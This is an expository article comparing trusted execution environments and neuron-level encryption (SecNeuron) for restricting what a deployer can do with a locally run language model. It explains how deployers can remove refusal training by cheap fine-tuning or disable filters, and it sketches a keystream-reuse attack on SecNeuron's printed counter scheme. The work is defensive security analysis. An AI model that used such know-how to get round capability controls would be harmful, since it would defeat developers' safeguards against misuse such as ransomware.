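# Trusted execution environments versus neuron-level encryption for controlling what a deployed language model can do

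## Controlling a model that runs on someone else's machine

Trusted execution environments and neuron-level encryption are two ways for the developer of a large language model to limit what a customer can do with the model on the customer's own computers. The developer trains the model and decides who may use which capability. The customer, called the deployer, runs the model on a machine it controls and is also the possible attacker. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of the hardware where the model can run without the deployer being able to look inside. Neuron-level encryption needs no special hardware. The developer encrypts parts of the model under different keys and gives each deployer only some of the keys.

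*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital that needs a model for medical diagnosis, runs it on its own server, and should not be able to use it to write code. The developer might want this restriction because it licenses each domain separately, or because a model that writes good code can also write ransomware. Coding is then a withheld capability, meaning one that the model learned in training but that this deployer is not authorised to use.

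Hospitals do run models on their own premises. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months with a local copy of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download). *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews Chinese hospitals' announcements from the two months after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Every hospital that disclosed its set-up ran the model locally, partly because of policy and partly because it is hard to strip identifying details from patient records. In these cases, though, the hospitals got all the model's abilities, and the hospital with a licence for diagnosis only is still hypothetical.

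### Why the usual safeguards fail

A developer that serves a model from its own data centre can refuse the hospital's coding requests in several ways. It can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's input. It can run input and output filters, which are separate programs that block some of what goes into or comes out of the model. It can also train the model itself to refuse. Wang and colleagues point out that such measures assume that somebody honestly enforces the constraints on users, and that the developer knows in advance what counts as abuse and has the resources to adjust the model accordingly.

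On the hospital's server, the administrator can edit the system prompt and choose not to run the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. A licence check built into the software has a similar weakness. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI models that run on phones, notes that such checks run in client-side code, which the device's owner can reverse engineer and repackage.

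Refusal training is harder to strip out, because it is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. But whoever holds the weights can go on training them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on in place of the full set of weights. It also reports that Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. Llama 2 is a 2023 model, so these figures are dated, but the reason for them is general. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities and leaves them in place, so a model that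 has learned to refuse coding requests can still code.

Shipping a special medical edition does not solve this either. Wang and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned for code and another distilled (shrunk by training a small model to imitate a larger one) for writing stories, and both kept much of their ability at other tasks. The developer could try to remove the ability to code from the hospital's copy, but it would then have to make, store and send a separate version for every combination of permissions, and send another whenever the permissions changed.

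A developer also cannot withdraw a flawed model from people who have already downloaded its weights. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released for download.

A hospital is unlikely to misuse the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the highly motivated ones. But the developer cannot tell remotely which kind of deployer it has, or who else has gained access to the hospital's server.

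### Weights, neurons and what encryption covers

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, one for each word, and passes them through a stack of layers that multiply the numbers by weights and add up the results. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each word's list separately. The neurons in neuron-level encryption are the units of these MLP layers.

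One MLP neuron consists of a row of input weights *w*, a single number *b* (its bias) and a column of output weights *v*. Given an input list *x*, the neuron computes

a = σ(w · x + b)

and adds a × v to the output of the layer. The dot means "multiply each input by its weight and add up the products", and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the input row is (0.5, −1), the bias is 0.3 and the output column is (4, 0). For the input (2, 1) the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the neuron adds (1.2, 0) to the output. For the input (0, 1) the sum is −0.7, ReLU turns that into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. Because neurons respond to different inputs in this way, removing a well-chosen set of them can damage one task much more than another, although many neurons serve several tasks at once.

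A model's weights can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use by a processor. If they are encrypted at rest, a thief who steals the hospital's disk, or someone who copies the download, gets bytes that look random. To run the model, however, the processor has to multiply by the actual weights. Encryption destroys the numerical relations that training put into them, so ordinary arithmetic on the encrypted bytes produces noise. Software therefore decrypts the weights before inference (running the model to get an answer), which leaves plaintext weights in memory, where the machine's owner can run, copy or retrain them. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe tools that find where in a phone's memory an app has just decrypted its model, and copy the model out.

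Homomorphic encryption, unlike ordinary encryption, allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) rates its speed as low, compared with high for ordinary computing and high to medium for a trusted execution environment. Homomorphic encryption also does not by itself ensure that the machine carried out the right operations.

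### The two mechanisms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or alter. The consortium defines a TEE as providing some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change it, or change the code that works on it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the usual mechanism. Data is encrypted in main memory. The processor decrypts it on the way in with a key that no outside software can reach, works on it in isolation, and encrypts the result on the way out. Since graphics chips (GPUs) do most of a language model's arithmetic, a large model also needs GPU confidential computing, which extends the protected area to those chips. Cloud customers normally use a TEE to protect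 their data from the company that owns the server. In the hospital case, the developer is in the customer's position and the hospital is the untrusted host.

Attestation is a hardware-signed report that tells a remote party what software a TEE is running. The developer's server first sends the hospital's machine a fresh challenge. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE (a hash, which changes if any byte of the code changes), adds details such as the chip model and firmware version, and signs these together with the challenge. The developer's server then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved, and that the challenge is the one it sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The server should release the key to the weights only after these checks, over a connection that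 ends inside the TEE. ANSSI warns that the fingerprint covers only what was in memory at the start. Code loaded later goes unchecked unless the approved software itself checks everything it loads.

Neuron-level encryption encrypts the weights of individual neurons under different keys, so that a user can decrypt only some of them. In SecNeuron, the system Wang and colleagues built, the developer estimates which neurons matter for which task, sorts them into groups and encrypts each group under its own key. Every customer downloads the same encrypted file. A hospital, for example, receives the keys for the diagnosis neurons and for the neurons that all tasks share. The neurons specific to coding stay encrypted, and the software removes them from the hospital's running model.

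Neuron-level encryption provides logical isolation. The keys a user holds determine which capabilities they can use, and no physical barrier surrounds the running model. This protection depends on ciphers and on keeping the keys safe, so a flaw in a particular processor does not unlock the coding neurons. But it covers only what remains encrypted. Once the hospital has decrypted the diagnosis neurons, their weights are in ordinary memory as plaintext, and the hospital can do what it likes with them.

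### Secret weights and limited tasks

Keeping the weights secret and limiting which tasks the model performs are separate goals. A hospital could run the full model inside a TEE without ever seeing the weights and still ask it to write ransomware, because nothing would limit the model's tasks. The hospital could also hold a plaintext copy of every neuron it has keys for, and that copy might be unable to write usable code. The task limit would then work, at least until someone tried to retrain the copy, even though those neurons were no longer secret.

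Wang and colleagues rely on this difference when they write that TEEs protect a model's parameters but "cannot prevent abuses". This is a fair description of how people have used TEEs, since all the TEE defences listed in the survey by Huang and colleagues address model stealing. But it seems too strong as a claim about what a TEE could do, because many TEEs can run arbitrary code, including a filter that the deployer cannot switch off. How well such a filter can tell diagnosis from coding is a separate question. Protecting the weights also helps enforce task limits, because a deployer who never obtains the weights cannot retrain them to get around those limits.

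### Seven attackers and three positions

Whether a scheme works depends on whom it has to stop. Seven attackers cover the ground:

1. A downloader with no keys, who has copied the encrypted model from wherever the developer published it. Wang and colleagues call this a passive attacker.
2. A partly authorised deployer who only sends prompts. The hospital may use diagnosis, and somebody there tries to coax code out of the model by clever wording. This attacker has query access: it sends inputs and reads outputs, and neither sees nor changes the weights.
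3. A partly authorised deployer who copies or retrains the weights, for instance by training the diagnosis model on programming examples until it can code again.
4. Colluding deployers, or one deployer over time. A hospital with the keys for diagnosis and a software firm with the keys for coding might pool them. A single customer could do the same alone by keeping what it decrypted under last year's licence and adding this year's.
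5. An owner with physical access to the chips, who can attach probes to the wiring between processor and memory or, with enough equipment, open the chip itself. The consortium expects confidential computing to withstand the simpler attacks of this sort and excludes the long, invasive ones. ANSSI is blunter and states that hardware vendors put physical attacks outside their guarantees.
6. A third party on the machine, such as a cloud operator, another customer on the same server, or malware. Here the hospital may be a victim alongside the developer.
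7. A compromised chip maker or key service. Someone with the manufacturer's signing keys could forge attestation reports, and someone inside the service that issues decryption keys could hand out the ones for coding.

A single deployer, such as a hospital, can fall into several of these categories at once. If prompts fail, it may try retraining the model, and if the weights are locked in a TEE on its own premises, it can spend as long as it wants attacking the hardware.

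There are three positions on how to control a model that runs on someone else's machine. The first is to encrypt the neurons and rely on keys alone, on the grounds that the deployer's copy lacks any capability whose neurons stay encrypted, however the deployer changes the surrounding software. The second is to run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), on the grounds that a deployer who never has access to the plaintext weights can't copy or retrain them. The third is to decrypt only the authorised neurons, inside a TEE, which Wang and colleagues suggest as an extension of their design.

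## The case for encrypting neurons and relying on keys alone

With keys alone, the hospital can run its share of the model on whatever graphics chips it already owns. Once the keys have arrived, the server can stay offline. The developer does not have to trust a chip maker's promises about sealed memory.

The bigger attraction is that the restriction does not depend on the model refusing requests. A well-chosen prompt may get code out of a model that has only learned to refuse, but it cannot activate neurons that SecNeuron has removed. For this to work, the developer has to find neurons that matter for coding and little else, and the encryption has to protect them from a customer who has the model file, the machine it runs on and plenty of time.

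### Finding each task's neurons

The developer starts with a sample of text for each task. Wang and colleagues used public datasets, including code from GitHub, biomedical questions, emails from the energy company Enron and short children's stories. (Their "Math" task used a physics dataset.) The developer runs the model on each sample and records how strongly every neuron responds. The response is the number *a* in the formula a = σ(w · x + b), and a neuron's importance for a task is the average size of that number:

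I(t, n) = average of |a| for neuron n over the sample texts of task t

Importance alone is a poor guide, because some neurons respond strongly to everything, and removing them would damage diagnosis along with coding. SecNeuron therefore subtracts a penalty for being important elsewhere:

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × (the largest I(t′, n) on any other task t′)

The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, the score is just importance, and a larger λ favours specialised neurons. Wang and colleagues found that selecting neurons by the penalised score did more damage to withheld tasks and less to authorised ones than selecting them by importance alone.

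For each task, SecNeuron then ranks the neurons by score and selects from the top, stopping before the running total reaches a fraction τ of the sum of all scores. A larger τ selects more neurons, which restricts the task more firmly when the developer withholds it but makes damage to other tasks more likely. Wang and colleagues set τ by trial and error, and suggest larger values for sensitive tasks.

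This example uses a model with eight neurons and three tasks (diagnosis, coding and maths), with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9. Negative scores count as zero to simplify the arithmetic, whereas SecNeuron normalises the scores.

| Neuron | Importance for diagnosis | Importance for coding | Importance for maths | Scores above zero | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | diagnosis 8 | diagnosis only |
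| 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | diagnosis 6 | diagnosis only |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 | coding 9 | coding only |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | coding 7 | coding only |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 | maths 8 | maths only |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | maths 6 | maths only |
| 7 | 0 | 8 | 8 | coding 4, maths 4 | coding and maths |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 on each task | common |

Neuron 3's coding score, for example, is 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9. The coding scores add up to 23, and 90% of that is 20.7. SecNeuron selects neurons 3, 4 and 7, which total 20, and stops there because adding neuron 8 would bring the total to 23. The same procedure selects neurons 1 and 2 for diagnosis, and 5, 6 and 7 for maths. It doesn't select neuron 8 for any task, although all of them use it.

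This measure of importance is crude because it ignores the output weights *v*, so a neuron can score highly and still have little effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that average activation may not be the best choice, and a better measure could replace it without changing the encryption.

### Groups, keys and rules

SecNeuron next splits the neurons into non-overlapping groups. Each group holds the neurons selected for one particular combination of tasks, and one further group holds the neurons not selected for any task. Three tasks allow up to eight groups, and the example uses five. The maximum doubles with each added task, though many groups will be empty in practice.

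Each group of neurons gets its own random key and a rule about who may have it. Anyone authorised for coding can get the key to the coding-only neurons. The key to neuron 7 has the rule "coding OR maths", and the key to neuron 8 is open to anyone authorised for at least one task. Wang and colleagues build these OR rules in permanently, so that withholding one task never takes away a shared neuron that an authorised task needs.

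A hospital with permission for diagnosis therefore decrypts neurons 1, 2 and 8. If it later buys permission for maths, it also gets 5, 6 and 7. It then holds six of the eight neurons, including one that coding uses, and the restriction on coding depends entirely on the hospital not having neurons 3 and 4.

To enforce the rules, SecNeuron uses ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE). In ordinary public-key encryption, the sender encrypts a message for a particular recipient. In CP-ABE the sender encrypts it under a rule, such as "Institution = Hospital AND Licence = True", and anyone whose attributes satisfy the rule can decrypt it. The steps are as follows:

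1. The developer generates a public key, which it uses to encrypt, and a master secret key, which it keeps.
2. It encrypts each group's key material under that group's rule and publishes the results alongside the model.
3. When the hospital signs up, the developer uses the master key to make a secret key that encodes the hospital's attributes.
4. The hospital tries its secret key on each published ciphertext. The ones whose rules it satisfies open, and the rest do not.

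CP-ABE has no separate licence check that the machine's owner could delete, as they could in ordinary software, because decryption fails unless the key's attributes satisfy the access policy. It also prevents people from combining attributes from different keys, because each secret key contains its own random number. A hospital without a licence therefore cannot add the "Licence = True" part of a bank's key to its own.

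CP-ABE is too slow for billions of weights, so it protects only the group keys. For the weights themselves SecNeuron uses AES, the standard fast cipher, in counter mode (AES-CTR). AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. In counter mode the software feeds it a series of counter values and gets back a stream of random-looking bytes, the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the data by XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

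ciphertext block = plaintext block XOR AES(key, counter)

Applying the same keystream again cancels it out, so encryption and decryption are the same step. Counter mode also lets software decrypt any neuron without first decrypting the ones before it, which is why Wang and colleagues chose it.

### Decryption on the deployer's server

The hospital now has an encrypted model and a few AES keys. Its software has to work out which key goes with which neuron, and SecNeuron offers two ways to do this.

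With transmission-efficient decryption, the developer sends no list. The hospital's software tries every key it has on every neuron and checks whether the result looks like trained weights. The check is easy for floating-point weights because a wrong key scrambles the exponent and produces enormous values. In properly decrypted neurons of OPT, an open model family from Meta, the largest input weight was between 0.01 and 0.17. Weights stored as single bytes always lie between −128 and 127, so the software checks their distribution instead. Trained weights cluster around certain values, while wrongly decrypted ones spread out evenly. Wang and colleagues measured this unevenness in several models and found a wide gap between properly and wrongly decrypted weights, with no errors.

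Computation-efficient decryption uses a list that records which key each neuron needs, so the software can skip the neurons it has no key for. For OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the list takes 513 KB, or about one byte for each of roughly half a million MLP neurons.

Either way, the software prunes any neurons it could not decrypt. The remaining model runs normally, with no cryptography during inference. It is also a little smaller, since withholding a single task removed about 12% of the MLP neurons.

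### What a change of permission costs

Wang and colleagues measured the overhead on OPT-6.7B with five tasks. They compared it with a naive method in which the developer re-encrypts and resends the whole model whenever a customer's permissions change.

| | Computing time, first deployment | Data sent, first deployment | Computing time, permission change | Data sent, permission change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
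| Developer, SecNeuron | 136.65 s | 6.4 GB + 8.9 KB | 0.006 s | 694 bytes |
| Deployer, trying every key | 167.48 s | same | 167.48 s | same |
| Deployer, using the list | 44.87 s | 513 KB more | 44.87 s | same |
| Developer, naive method | 136.41 s | 6.4 GB | 136.41 s | 6.4 GB |

This is SecNeuron's clearest practical advantage. The 694 bytes are the hospital's new secret key, which stays the same size however large the model is. If a thousand customers each bought one more capability, the developer would send them less than a megabyte in total, compared with 6.4 terabytes under the naive method. The saving applies to granting permissions, and withdrawing one is harder because a customer can keep a key it has already received.

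Most of the remaining burden falls on the hospital. If decryption time grows in proportion to size, a model of 235 billion parameters at one byte each would take about 27 minutes with the list and an hour and 40 minutes without it. Better software should cut these times a lot. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted file format for language models that also needs no special hardware. In a loading test, AES decryption of a 300 MiB block of weights took 0.055 seconds, or more than 5 GB a second, whereas SecNeuron's encryptor managed about 47 MB a second. The machines differ, but a hundredfold gap suggests that AES itself is not what makes SecNeuron slow. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the loading time in their own system to copying data in memory.

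### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2 models with 6.7 to 30 billion parameters. Their main measure was next-token accuracy, which is how often the model correctly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This suits their purpose because it tests whether the model can do a task, whereas counting refusals would test only whether it declines.

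In the tests with two tasks, accuracy on the authorised task stayed within 2% of the original. Accuracy on the withheld task dropped by more than 40% or fell below 25%, although it sometimes stayed higher for coding. Someone who downloaded the file without any keys got 0% on every task.

The 2% figure does not hold when the developer withholds several tasks at once. In the five-task test on Gemma-2-27B, withholding health, email and coding lowered accuracy on the authorised story task from 60.1% to 56.0%, and on maths from 86.4% to 82.7%. On OPT-6.7B, withholding email and coding but not health lowered maths accuracy by nearly four percentage points. These losses are modest, but they suggest that each additional restriction removes some neurons that the remaining tasks were using. A hospital licensed for one task out of twenty might lose more accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did not test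 such a case.

The result closest to the hospital example is that accuracy on a dataset of malicious programs fell from 59% to 15% without the coding neurons. Wang and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-27B a prompt that someone might use to get ransomware. The full model wrote suitable code, while the restricted one produced nothing meaningful but could still answer maths questions.

If the 15% is next-token accuracy, like the other figures, far fewer than 15% of the malicious programs would work. A program is hundreds of tokens long and a few wrong ones can break it, so a model that gets six out of seven wrong is useless for programming. The figure is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to restore the ability by further training.

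Two further tests concerned training data. A model can memorise some of its training data, so a customer might extract private information from a domain they have no permission to use. Wang and colleagues authorised OPT-6.7B for stories, withheld email, and ran an attack designed to reconstruct personal details from the Enron emails. Its success rate fell from about 30% to below 5%. They then withheld scientific papers and ran a membership inference attack, which tries to identify whether particular documents were in the training data. Its AUROC score fell to about 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing. For a developer that trained on licensed or confidential data, these results may matter as much as the limits on abuse.

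The method also worked on an image classifier. Withholding the ability to classify food pictures lowered accuracy on them from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on animals, landscapes and vehicles fell by about one percentage point or less in each case. Among the language models, those with more neurons had better results, which is encouraging for larger systems. But OPT and Galactica date from 2022 and Gemma-2 from 2024, and the largest model tested has 30 billion parameters. Whether the neurons of a current frontier model separate as well is an open question.

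### What the theorems assume

Wang and colleagues support the design with a definition and three theorems. The definition, the Task Controllability Principle, states what a developer needs from the neurons. For every task t there has to be a set of neurons S′(t), chosen from those selected for the task, such that:

- the sets for any two different tasks do not overlap, and
- removing S′(t) pushes the model's performance on t below a limit δ(t), which the developer sets.

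The developer has to test whether a given model and list of tasks meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues report that they could readily find such sets in large models, at about 15% of the neurons per task. They advise against dividing tasks too finely, so Python and Java, for instance, should count as one task. This limits what a developer can sell or forbid. The developer can block a hospital from using the model for coding, but probably cannot let a software firm write ordinary programs while preventing it from writing ransomware, because both draw on much the same skills.

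The formal definition also seems slightly too weak for its purpose. In the example, coding uses neurons 3, 4 and 7, and maths uses neurons 5, 6 and 7. Suppose that removing neuron 7 alone would break coding, but removing 3 and 4 would not. The developer could then pick neuron 7 as the set for coding and neurons 5 and 6 as the set for maths. These sets do not overlap, so the principle holds (assuming that diagnosis and maths also fail without their sets). But a customer authorised for maths gets neuron 7 under the OR rule and can still code. The developer needs a set of coding neurons that no other task selected. Wang and colleagues clearly intend this, since they write just before the definition that each task needs enough neurons "with no intersection with other tasks". Adding that condition to the definition would close the gap.

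The first theorem limits the number of tasks. Each task has a smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks it. The principle can hold only if the sizes of these sets add up to no more than the number of neurons in the model, because sets that do not overlap cannot together contain more neurons than the model has. If each task needed 15% of the neurons to itself, there would be room for six tasks. A developer can use this condition to rule out a list of tasks that is too long, but not to show that a shorter list will work.

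The second theorem states that SecNeuron is IND-CPA secure if CP-ABE and AES-CTR are. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, explain IND-CPA as a game in which an attacker submits pairs of messages and gets back encryptions of either always the left message or always the right one. The scheme is secure if the attacker has no better than a 50% chance of guessing which. The proof is short and shows that anyone who could win the game against SecNeuron could also win it against one of the two ciphers it uses. The theorem covers what an outsider can learn from the encrypted neurons, but not what a model can do with the neurons that the hospital has decrypted.

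The third theorem states that customers cannot combine their permissions to reach a task that none of them has. It assumes that both ciphers are secure and that the Task Controllability Principle holds. The proof considers three attempts:

- Customers might try to calculate a missing key from the ones they have. They would fail, because each key is random and unrelated to the others.
- They might combine their attributes to satisfy a rule that none of them satisfies alone, which CP-ABE prevents.
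- They might put together all the shared neurons they can decrypt. Someone with diagnosis and someone with maths could pool whatever neurons those tasks share with coding. They would still lack the neurons that only coding uses, and by assumption coding fails without them.

The last step needs the stronger version of the principle. It also assumes the weights are fixed, so the theorem does not cover colluders who retrain the model they have assembled. Wang and colleagues exclude the case in which one customer with access to diagnosis and another with access to coding share what each is entitled to.

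### The encryption as printed

The second and third theorems assume that SecNeuron uses its ciphers correctly. In two places the printed algorithms do not seem to.

The smaller problem is the length of the keys. Wang and colleagues write that an attacker without the right key would have to search through 2^128 possibilities, but their algorithms for encryption and decryption both generate a "64-bit AES key". AES keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long, as Mouha and Dworkin note. This may be a slip, and standard AES software would reject a 64-bit key anyway. It would matter if the real program generated 64 random bits and padded them to the required length. An attacker who could test a trillion keys a second would need about seven months to try all 2^64 possibilities, compared with about 10^19 years for 2^128.

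The counters are the more serious problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for counter mode, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2001), requires every counter value to be different across all messages encrypted under one key. SecNeuron's printed algorithm starts the counter at the neuron's index, so neuron 3 would use counter values 3, 4, 5 and so on, one for each 16-byte block of its weights. Neuron 4, under the same coding key, would use 4, 5, 6 and so on. The same key and counter always produce the same keystream, so the second block of neuron 3 and the first block of neuron 4 would get identical keystreams.

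An MLP neuron in OPT-6.7B has 4,096 input weights, which fill 256 blocks at one byte each. Two adjacent neurons in the same group would share 255 of the 256 keystream blocks that cover their input weights. If the index restarts from zero in every layer, neurons with the same index in different layers would share all 256.

Suppose, for example, that neurons 3 and 4 are encrypted with the same keystream byte, 10110010. A weight of 5 in neuron 3 (00000101) becomes 10110111, and a weight of 3 in neuron 4 (00000011) becomes 10110001. Someone who has only the two encrypted bytes can XOR them, which cancels the keystream and leaves 00000110, the XOR of 5 and 3. If that person also knows that the first weight is 5, they can calculate the second. Mouha and Dworkin compare this to using a one-time pad twice and call the resulting attack "devastating".

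The neurons the hospital is allowed to decrypt would not help it, because they are encrypted under other keys. It would need to know the weights of at least one coding neuron, which it might if the developer had built the model on a public one and left some layers unchanged. Each known neuron would then reveal most of its close neighbours in the group.

Even without a known neuron, the hospital could try a statistical attack. If about 15% of the neurons are in the coding group, each keystream block would encrypt the input weights of roughly 38 of them. Trained weights are unevenly distributed, and SecNeuron's own check for correct decryption relies on this. For each byte of keystream, the hospital could try all 256 possible values and keep those that turn the 38 encrypted bytes into plausible weights. This would probably yield approximate weights, with some signs uncertain, and these may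 be good enough to start retraining from.

All this concerns the algorithm as printed, and the program that Wang and colleagues tested may work differently. Encryption libraries often take a nonce (a number used only once) along with the counter. If the program passes the neuron's index as the nonce, neighbouring neurons do not share keystream. Only the code would show whether it does. The accuracy results do not depend on this, because they measure what the model can do with neurons missing, however the developer hid them.

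The flaw is also easy to fix. In one method Dworkin gives, the first half of the 16-byte counter block holds a number unique to each message, and the second half counts the blocks. SecNeuron could use the neuron's index as the unique number, provided that the index never repeats within a group and that a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights form one continuous message. This would not increase the file size.

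Other designs already guard against nonce reuse. Zhu and colleagues encrypt each weight matrix under a fresh random key with its own starting value, which adds about 0.25 KB per matrix, or 178 KB for all of Qwen3-32B. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each user a separate credential to a shared model and explicitly forbids repeating a nonce under the same user's key.

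Counter mode also does not detect tampering, and better counters would not fix this. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so someone who intercepts the download could alter the hospital's model without having any key. This does not help the hospital unlock coding, but the hospital would want to know if someone had altered its diagnostic model. The usual remedy is an authentication tag, a short code that no longer matches if the data changes. Zhu and colleagues attach one to every matrix and sign the file's header. For SecNeuron, a 16-byte tag on each of OPT-6.7B's half a million neurons would add about 8 MB to a 6.4 GB file.

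### Building the lock in during training

SecNeuron is applied to a model that has already been trained, so it depends on whatever separation between tasks the training happened to produce. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create that separation during training. In its Tiered Language Models, the developer publishes all the weights unencrypted. The key is a list of which neurons and attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) to swap between layers. The published model works normally without the key, and a user who has the key can rearrange about 5% of the weights to give the model additional abilities.

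The developer first trains both arrangements on public text, but adjusts the movable 5% of weights only through the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, while penalizing any change in the public arrangement's behavior.

A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement but made no progress in its public one. A 180-million-parameter model memorised 400 facts about invented people, recalling all of them with the key and none without it. Recall stayed near zero until an attacker had more than 90% of the key. The extra computation can be as low as about 5% of ordinary pretraining, and El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up 266 KiB.

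El Feghali and colleagues also compare their method with password locking, in which a developer trains a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on a small number of examples was enough to unlock such a model. When El Feghali and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method, training the public arrangement on half of the invented biographies, it recalled nothing from the other half. That is a good sign, but facts about invented people are easy to protect because knowing one person's job and salary doesn't help a model guess another's. A model that learns to write some programs, by contrast, gets better at writing others.

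SecNeuron is still the better fit for the hospital and the software firm. In tiered models, each permission level includes everything below it, so a developer could not give diagnosis to one customer and coding to another without giving one of them both. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and they found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves. A developer would also have to train its model from scratch, because rearranging a finished model's weights destroys what it has learned.

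## The case for a trusted execution environment

A deployer that uses SecNeuron or a tiered model has working weights in ordinary memory and can copy them or train them further. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the deployer can only send prompts and read answers, much as if the model were in the developer's own data centre.

This has several advantages for the developer. The hospital cannot retrain the model, and customers who collude have no keys or neurons to pool. If the model turns out to be flawed, the developer can stop handing out the key. The hospital benefits too, because it gets the complete model. The approach also works whether or not diagnosis and coding use different neurons. Limiting the model's tasks would still require a filter or something similar inside the TEE.

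Some companies already use TEEs to protect models on customers' premises. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs that large models run on, publishes a reference architecture in which the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights" on hardware that the customer runs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, among the companies that protect proprietary weights this way. Deepgram does the same with speech models for regulated industries.

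### One session, from start-up to answer

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence. The TEE in this design is a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer with its own operating system, whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version of the technology is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. For the hospital, a session would go as follows:

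1. **Preparation.** The developer builds a disk image for the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image should contain the inference server, the attestation software, start-up code, GPU libraries and very little else, with remote login switched off. The developer signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes a policy that states which software and hardware may receive the key. It has to trust its own build system and the suppliers of the software in the image. The hospital has to trust the developer, because a malicious image could leak patient records.
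2. **Launch.** The hospital's administrators set up the host computer, switch the GPU to confidential mode and start the image. The developer trusts them only to keep the service running. They can refuse to start it or pull the plug, but they should learn nothing about the weights by doing so.
3. **Measured boot.** As the virtual machine starts, each piece of software takes a hash of the next one before running it, and the results go into a record that later software cannot rewrite. A different kernel, driver or inference server produces a different record. The hospital therefore cannot quietly substitute an inference server that saves the weights to disk. This step relies on the processor's maker and on the firmware that starts the chain.
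4. **Signed report.** The developer's verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and ties it to that nonce. The developer has to trust Intel or AMD, and also NVIDIA, to have built chips that report truthfully and to keep their signing keys secret.
5. **Check.** The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in the wrong state. Whoever runs the verifier and whoever draws up the list both have to be honest.
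6. **Key release.** A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key over an encrypted channel into the virtual machine. The developer has to trust the broker's administrators, who could give the key to anybody.
7. **Decryption.** The virtual machine reads the encrypted weights, decrypts them in protected memory and passes them to the GPU. This relies on both chip makers again, and on the GPU driver. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can see plaintext weights to be inside the attested boundary.
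8. **Inference and output.** The hospital sends a prompt over an encrypted connection, the model runs, and the answer comes back as ordinary text that the hospital can keep. The developer has to trust the inference server, because a bug that let a crafted prompt read the server's memory could expose the weights.

A developer using a trusted execution environment depends on two chip makers, the programmers who wrote the software in the image, and whoever runs the key service, while one using SecNeuron depends on two ciphers and its own handling of keys.

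NVIDIA's design has the developer load the keys into a key management service on the customer's premises, which calls for some care when the customer is the suspected attacker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns that service to a separate "key-release authority", which by default has no administrative control over the host. It also states that the design offers no protection if a key-release administrator is compromised. A developer that distrusts the hospital should therefore run the service itself, or at least make sure no hospital employee can administer it.

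The list of approved values raises a similar problem. In NVIDIA's version of the sequence for containers (packaged applications that run in a cluster), the platform operator, here the hospital, helps register those values. If nobody else reviewed its entries, the hospital could approve its own modified image, and every later check would pass.

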